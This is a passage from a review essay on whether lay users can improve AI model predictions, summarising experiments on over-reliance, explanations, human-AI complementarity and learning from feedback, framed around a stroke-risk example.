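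The network is normally wrong about 4% of the time, but it was wrong in 43% of the cases the researchers chose. If people recognised right and wrong readings at the same rates in ordinary use, they would judge about 99% of readings correctly in Arabic numerals and 88% in Kannada. Someone who accepted every reading would be right 96% of the time. Checking the model would therefore make people who knew the numerals more accurate and people who didn't less accurate.

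People who can't recognise a model's errors also have trouble learning how far to trust it. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people an image classifier that was equally accurate for everyone but made its errors early for some and late for others. Novices overestimated its accuracy even after seeing several errors. More knowledgeable participants could notice the errors, and those who saw correct results first adjusted their trust as they went along. Those who saw errors first gave them too much weight and trusted the classifier less from then on.

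### Giving people knowledge of lending

Comparisons between tasks or groups can't fully separate the effect of knowledge from other differences. Dikmen and Burns, in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), instead gave domain knowledge to only some participants. All were non-experts who used a simulator to choose loans to invest in, with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Ford and Keane describe the extra information as explaining why a given factor influences the decision.

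Participants with this information relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and said they trusted it less, but their overall investing performance did not change. *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Dikmen's doctoral thesis, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 60 participants. Some had the knowledge on a separate display, some had it built into the assistant, and some had none. The thesis reports that participants with the knowledge performed the task better, but that it had only a limited effect on how they saw the AI system.

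In both accounts, knowledge reduced over-reliance, but they differ on whether it improved results. Reducing over-reliance may or may not improve results, because people who become more sceptical may also reject good advice. For example, an investor who rejects two more bad recommendations and two more good ones may end up no better off. With about 20 people in each condition, a real difference in performance would also be easy to miss.

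### How people use what they know

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) studied how people decide when to override a model by asking 26 participants to think aloud. (This is a different Chen from the one behind the theorems.) Half of the participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Most were highly educated and had experience of machine learning.

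Participants first answered 16 questions alone and later answered them again with a model's predictions and explanations. For eight questions, the explanation used LIME to show how much each fact or word counted toward the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

Participants had three kinds of reason for overriding the model. Some had a strong view of the answer, such as the participant who ignored a prediction about a truck driver because private haulage pays well. Others disagreed with how the model used a feature, for instance because it gave too little weight to age. Others saw signs that the model was unreliable, such as wrong predictions for both similar cases. The first two kinds of reason require task knowledge, while the third requires very little.

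| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person with predictions and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with predictions and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

The feature weights mainly made people agree with the model more often. People who saw them became more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When a participant's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the participant kept the right answer 13 of 31 times when shown feature weights, compared with 24 of 38 times when shown similar cases.

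People shown feature weights gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one in 18 cases. In eight, they admitted that they had no strong view of the answer. In six, they switched because the explanation matched what they believed, though sometimes they had looked at only some of the features. In the other four, they followed the prediction even though they disagreed with the explanation.

Intuitions about features also misled people when the model was right. Six times, participants shown feature weights abandoned a correct answer that the model agreed with, mostly because they objected to a detail such as the exact weight of one feature. No participants shown similar cases did this. Someone reading a scoring system could likewise reject a good prediction because two points for diabetes seemed too many.

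The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 70.0% with similar cases, and to 52.5% with feature weights. The similar cases came with true answers, which are information from outside the model, so it doesn't contradict the theorems if people with little task knowledge benefit from them. Valerie Chen and colleagues also chose these five for their low scores, which were probably due partly to bad luck and would have risen somewhat anyway.

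With similar cases, participants achieved complementary performance on both tasks, but this depended on the mix of questions. The researchers chose questions so that the model was wrong on 37.5% of them, while on ordinary cases it is wrong about 19% of the time for income and 25% for professions. If participants had corrected errors and rejected correct predictions at the same rates on an ordinary mix, they would have been right about 81% of the time for income and 76% for professions, almost the same as the model alone.

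### Explanations that were visibly wrong

Most people know to judge a person's age from the face rather than the background. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested whether people use such knowledge to judge an explanation. The study asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Some saw a model's estimate, and some also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had supposedly influenced it.

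The genuine maps highlighted areas such as the eyes and the lines on the face. A second kind, from a deliberately flawed model, often highlighted the background as well. A third kind highlighted random patches of background.

| | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 10.0 |
| Model alone | 8.5 |
| Person with the estimate only | 8.4 |
| Person with the estimate and a genuine map | 8.0 |
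| Person with the estimate and the flawed model's map | 8.5 |
| Person with the estimate and a random map | 8.7 |

The estimates made people more accurate, but none of the maps had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The faulty maps also didn't significantly reduce people's trust, which the researchers measured by how close their guesses were to the estimates. Participants rated how clear and reasonable the explanations were on a scale of 1 to 7, giving the random maps 4.7 and the genuine ones 5.4. One person said the AI system had done badly at recognising facial features, but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right. As in the income experiment, people's opinion of the prediction seems to have mattered more than their opinion of the explanation.

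The trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect on trust. Within its margin of error, random maps could have moved people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the estimates. The trial shows that people may not act on a bad explanation even when they know enough to recognise it. Ignoring the faulty maps was reasonable here, though, because all the estimates came from the same good model. People who rejected an estimate because of a strange map would, on average, have made their guess worse.

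Experts may be more likely to act on such a mismatch, but relying on their knowledge can also mislead them. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) distinguished whether a post-hoc explanation describes the model faithfully from whether it agrees with knowledge of the subject. The tasks included detecting a collapsed lung and telling male from female monarch butterflies. Experts' trust followed agreement with what they knew, while lay people's trust tended to follow faithfulness, though not all of the lay results were statistically significant. An expert might therefore trust a model because an explanation names the right medical sign, even if the model never used that sign, a risk that an interpretable model removes.

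*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which people with expertise in the subject could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI system. Those who had first received an explanation of the system's general logic judged their own ability more accurately, and delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the system's logic differed from their own. Lay users may not have their own way of doing the task to compare with the system's, as these participants did.

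### Whether the person or the model is stronger

Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that people with AI help sometimes did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. To compare results across tasks, they expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' *g*. A positive figure in this table means the combination did better.

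| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with an AI system than without one, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Neither the presence of an explanation nor the type of participant made a significant difference. The kind of task did matter, as combinations showed this loss when people chose between fixed options but not when they created something such as text or images.

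Vaccaro and colleagues use experiments by Cabrera and others to illustrate how the relative strength of people and AI affects their combined accuracy. The experiments used the same interface and the same level of AI accuracy for several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI system again 73%, and the two together 90%. A possible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the system.

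If so, the result supports the objection, because task knowledge would also help people recognise the model's errors. But people who know a task well don't always outperform a model. A cardiologist may know a great deal about strokes and still predict them less accurately than a good model, and the radiologists who gained nothing on average from AI predictions didn't lack medical knowledge. The experiments also differed in many ways besides whether the people or the model performed better.

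Lay users are usually less accurate than a well-tested model, so these averages suggest that they tend to make its predictions worse. The house-price experiment is an important exception, because people had photographs that the model lacked, and these made up for their lower accuracy.

### What complementary performance shows

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out mathematically when a combination can beat both sides. They classify each case by whether the person's first answer, the model's answer and the final answer are right. By their definitions, the combination beats the model alone only if

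$$P(\text{final right, model wrong})>P(\text{final wrong, model right})$$

This means people must correct more of the model's errors than they introduce. The model must also help correct people's own errors.

In the income task in Valerie Chen and colleagues' study, participants did better than the model when shown similar cases, because they corrected 15 of its errors and rejected 6 of its correct predictions. When shown feature weights, they corrected 7 errors and rejected 9 correct predictions, so they did worse than the model.

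Campagner and colleagues also examined seven clinical cases and found what they call a dominance trap. When an AI system is much more accurate than its users, they may stop correcting it and so miss the chance to improve on it. But even if people sometimes follow wrong advice, they and the system can still do better together than either would alone, as long as their errors are sufficiently unrelated. Outside information could help make them so, since a person who knows about the missed tablets should make mistakes on different patients than the list does.

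Researchers disagree about how much they can conclude from the poor average in the meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that, by the performance measures in these experiments, using either the person or the AI system alone would have been better. They suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI systems divide the work.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical participant answered about 30 questions in one session, with no practice and without being shown the correct answers afterwards. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the true outcomes. In their reanalysis, the average difference among experiments with explanations was −0.31 without such feedback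 and +0.30 with it. Without explanations, feedback had no clear effect.

This would explain why explanations made no difference on average in the original analysis, but the evidence is limited. The +0.30 estimate comes from only 24 results, and its uncertainty range (−0.18 to +0.48) includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that randomize it. If they are right about feedback, many earlier results describe people who, like the patient's relative, knew little about the task and had no way to learn more.

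Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to complementary performance as a measure. A poor judge and a poor model can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. A good average can hide worse results for some groups of people, and the measure ignores both the size of the gain and the effort it took. It also depends on knowing the true answers, so people can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular adjusted prediction.

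They propose treating past complementary performance as one piece of evidence that a way of combining people and models is reliable for a given task. For the stroke list, gathering that evidence would require having many relatives adjust its risks and then following their patients for a year.

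## Whether an explanation can supply the missing knowledge

Most lay users lack the task knowledge that Chen and colleagues consider necessary, and few can acquire it before they must act on a prediction. Some researchers think a better explanation could make up for that lack. It might give users an answer they can check, teach them about the task, provide evidence from outside the model, or respond to their questions.

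### Checking instead of solving

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the prediction. In its main example, an AI system answers that there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. The user then only has to follow the path and see whether it crosses a wall, whereas without it she would have to solve the maze herself or trust the system blindly. Similarly, if a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the relevant sentence in a trusted source, a reader can confirm the answer in seconds.

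Checking still takes some knowledge, since the user has to know that a path can't cross a wall. But this is far less than she would need to solve a large maze, so the objection is weaker for tasks like this one.

Even an answer about a maze isn't always easy to check. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, there may still be another way through. To check which of three exits is nearest, the user needs to see the shortest path to each.

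Fok and Weld compare 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, all of which showed complementary performance. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed none, and in the remaining three, people also achieved it without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld presumably knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

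*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the five results. In its first study, 340 online participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four options, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Half of them also saw a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the system was wrong. The highlights reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no notable difference in mazes of 10 or 25 squares. The researchers argue that people check an answer when the explanation saves them enough effort. Outside the laboratory, the explanation for a wrong answer rarely contains such a visible mistake.

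Written answers can come with sources to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults difficult factual questions and gave them answers that the researchers had prepared with AI systems. Some answers included a one-paragraph explanation, some had links to three sources, and some had both. The table shows how often participants agreed with the AI answer.

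| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI answer wrong (over-reliance) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Even with sources, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Participants in the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found the underlying evidence most useful, whether or not they had an explanation.

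Some explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader could catch this mistake with simple arithmetic, without knowing anything about South America. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, so other differences between the questions may account for the gap.

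A lay user can check much less of a stroke forecast. The patient's relative can confirm that his record contains a mini-stroke, that he matches neither of the first two lines of the list, and that the third line gives a stroke risk of 23.8%. This verifies that she has read the list correctly, but the list can't confirm whether he will have a stroke. Fok and Weld accept this limit for predictions of reoffending, because the outcome also depends on circumstances that neither the person nor the model has information about. To check the 23.8%, she would need to know what happened to many similar patients.

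The usual definition of over-reliance also suits forecasts badly. Patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so following the same prediction would be a mistake for one patient but not for another. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the user follows her own judgment or the model's according to which she should expect to be more accurate.

They also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than whether it lets the user check the answer. That may be true for someone who only has to accept or reject a prediction. But the relative wants to add a fact, and an unfaithful explanation could mislead her about whether the model has already used it.

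### Learning the task from a model

Users might also learn about the task from a model and apply that knowledge to later cases. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, using the fake hotel reviews from which Chen and colleagues took their "Chicago" example. Their main model gave each word a weight for or against a review being fake and was right about 86% of the time. They ran three experiments with 480 participants each.

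In the first experiment, some participants read guidelines from earlier research, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives and more often mention things outside the hotel, like a husband or a vacation. Others practised on ten reviews, and after judging each one, they were told whether it was fake and shown the ten words that had most influenced the model's prediction. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

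People who took a tutorial were right about 60% of the time. Every kind of tutorial led to better results than no training, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and for practice on randomly chosen reviews. So a short tutorial can teach people something about a task, but they still did far worse than the model.

Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest why. All 12 who had practised on examples were confused about why certain words counted as signs of a fake review, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Seven of them just memorised words or matched patterns, which is risky because a cue can stop working elsewhere. For example, a guest at a New York hotel might mention Chicago as a comparison. Someone who understands that people who invent a visit tend to leave out details could allow for this, but someone who has only memorised "Chicago"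 could not. The researchers conclude that tutorials should explain why a feature matters, which a list of word weights doesn't do.

In the second experiment, all participants took a tutorial and most also had help while they judged the new reviews. Highlighting important words in one colour made no significant difference to accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 70% when red marked signs of a fake review and green marked signs of a genuine one, and adding the model's prediction did not raise it significantly further. But the colours largely reveal the prediction, so a participant could call every mostly red review fake without learning anything about fake reviews. The first experiment is therefore better evidence of learning.

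The third experiment somewhat supports the case for simple models. It compared highlights from the simple word-weight model with those from BERT, a neural network that was right 91% of the time. People did better with the simple model's highlights, although BERT predicted more accurately.

Learning from a model is least useful for facts the model leaves out. For example, the relative could learn from the stroke list that an earlier stroke or mini-stroke is linked to a much higher risk, but she could learn nothing about missed tablets because the list doesn't include them.

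People also need feedback to learn. A reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that explanations help mainly when people find out the true outcomes. The researchers also looked more closely at three experiments with detailed data, where participants gradually learned to follow a more accurate AI system only if they had informative signals to learn from. They add that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. A relative's feedback would be both, since she would wait a year for a single outcome that depends partly on chance.

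Even explanations designed to reveal the answer may not help much. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning. In one task, participants judged which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Some saw ordinary heat maps, and others saw "oracle" maps that the researchers drew using simple rules. In the first task, the oracle maps always indicated the right answer.

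People who had oracle maps throughout were 75.6% accurate on the first task, compared with 67.8% for people without maps, and 68.1% accurate on the second, compared with 56.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only about six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. The participants' descriptions of the models are more informative. On the first task, people with oracle maps more often noticed that one model was actually detecting cars (42% against 17%). On the second, 83% of people without maps noticed that blurring never changed a "no" to a "yes", compared with 33% of those with oracle maps and 13% of those with ordinary ones. The maps may have drawn attention away from this simple pattern.

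### Adding evidence from outside the model

Designers can get around Chen and colleagues' theorems by adding evidence from outside the model, such as the similar cases with true answers in Valerie Chen and colleagues' study.

An explanation could also warn users about a model's known weaknesses. Chiang and Yin found that a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance, according to *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025). Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and others in which explaining an AI system's weaknesses improved people's performance in a control task. Such warnings probably need repeating for each case, because a single notice at the start backfired with less experienced people in Holstein and colleagues' house-price study.

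Another option is to point out useful evidence in the case itself. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Valerie Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes two projects. In the first, three popular kinds of post-hoc explanation did not help professional fraud analysts make better decisions than they made with the model's score alone. In the second, participants matched a summary to the right document, a simplified version of choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Popular explanations made their decisions worse, although most participants thought the highlights helped. Highlighting similar passages in the two texts worked better than either the explanations or the score alone. These highlights came from the documents instead of the model, and anyone who could read the passages could judge whether they matched.

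Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to find evidence that an existing recommendation has missed. For example, a doctor may have a risk estimate that a vision model has made from a chest X-ray, along with a radiologist's written report. The system reads the report and lists the findings that would improve the doctor's decision, given that she already has the estimate. The researchers define the value of those findings as

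$$V=\mathbb{E}[\hat U(S,Z)]-\mathbb{E}[\hat U(Z)]$$

Here $Z$ is the recommendation, $S$ is the set of findings, and $\hat U$ is the score for the best decision someone could make with the information in brackets. If the best possible decisions were right 70% of the time with the recommendation alone and 76% with the findings as well, the findings would be worth six percentage points. An enlarged heart might be a strong sign of disease but add no value if the recommendation already reflects it.

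To train the system, the researchers had a language model list the findings in past cases. They then used the known outcomes to estimate how each finding changes the probability of disease once the recommendation is taken into account. This estimate counts only what a finding adds to the recommendation, which addresses the double counting that human users are prone to. For each case, the researchers picked the smallest set of findings that improved the decision most. They trained the language model to reproduce these choices, then trained it further by rewarding it for findings that added value.

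The researchers tested the system with 232 online participants, who judged whether conversations between people and language models were toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of a large group of raters, and the recommendation came from one demographic group of those raters.

| Help in addition to the recommendation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Findings chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
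| A stronger model's prediction | 48.2% |
| Findings from ComplLLM | 60.9% |

Showing participants ComplLLM's findings raised their accuracy by 11 points, even though they could already read the whole conversation. The system must therefore have helped them use evidence they already had. The stronger model's prediction did not help, perhaps because it gave them no reason to change their minds.

This is among the best evidence that an explanation can make up for missing task knowledge, but it comes from one task in which the truth was a matter of opinion. A cardiologist and an internist reviewed the system's findings in six heart cases and mostly agreed with them, though the cardiologist noticed the system had missed one patient's history of heart problems. The method also discards rare findings because it can't estimate their value reliably, so it could overlook a "broken leg".

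If doctors' notes recorded which past patients had missed their tablets, a system like this could learn how much missed tablets add to the 23.8% and show the relative the result.

### Asking a language model

A language model can put an explanation into plain words and answer follow-up questions, which might suit lay users better than a chart or a formula. To test this, He and colleagues asked 306 people to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a prediction from a model that was right 70% of the time. More than three quarters of the participants had no background in machine learning.

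One group saw only the prediction. A second could consult a dashboard with five kinds of explanation. Two more groups got the same explanations from a chatbot with fixed options. For one of these groups, the chatbot also referred to the facts the participant had used to make the first decision. The last group could ask GPT-4 anything in their own words.

| | Final accuracy | Kept a right first answer when the model was wrong | Changed a wrong first answer when the model was right |
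|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% |
| Chatbot with fixed options | 67% | 23% | 60% |
| Chatbot that referred to the user's reasons | 64% | 26% | 52% |
| Free conversation with GPT-4 | 63% | 11% | 48% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group did worse than the model alone. Over-reliance rose sharply with every kind of explanation, most of all with GPT-4. People who talked to GPT-4 were also the worst of the groups given explanations at identifying which facts most affected the model's predictions. GPT-4 is now old, and a newer system might explain the loan model more accurately.

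Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested written explanations without conversation. Their 320 participants predicted people's incomes or students' results with help from GPT-4o, which explained its predictions in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, but they led people to follow both correct and incorrect predictions more often. Participants learned after every case whether they had been correct, so the study combined explanations with feedback, which Berger and colleagues consider promising. This combination did not improve accuracy, at least over 26 cases.

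Other experiments had better results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations had a small benefit, raising the odds of a correct decision by about 16% without measurably reducing people's willingness to override wrong advice.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a much larger benefit on one task and none on another. The first task used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, chosen so that the AI system answered 60% of them correctly.

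| | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, and people who saw them did better than the AI system. The study had no group without AI help on this task, so it can't establish complementary performance. Each group had only 20 people, and the result depends on how often the AI system is wrong. If people accepted and corrected answers at the same rates with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 85% of the time, so they would do better to follow the system's answers.

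On visual puzzles, explanations from an older language model did not improve accuracy over the prediction alone. When the AI system was wrong, people who saw the explanations found the right answer only 16.2% of the time. In a separate study of 27 people, explanations for such puzzles increased confidence but not accuracy.

The difference may arise because readers can check a written argument about a logic question step by step. But Fok and Weld had classified explanations for logic questions as not allowing verification, which suggests that it is hard to predict which explanations people will be able to check.

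Users' impressions are also a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

The relative may benefit most from telling a language model about the missed tablets and asking how much they raise the risk after a mini-stroke. The loan, income and puzzle experiments did not test this kind of conversation, because their participants had no facts that the AI system lacked. A language model's training data include medical research, so its answer could contain the task knowledge that the stroke list lacks. She would still have to judge whether the figure was right and whether it applied to patients like this one. A fluent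 explanation could make her more confident in a wrong figure, as it did for Kim and colleagues' participants. She could ask for the study behind the figure and read it, though most of those participants never opened a source.
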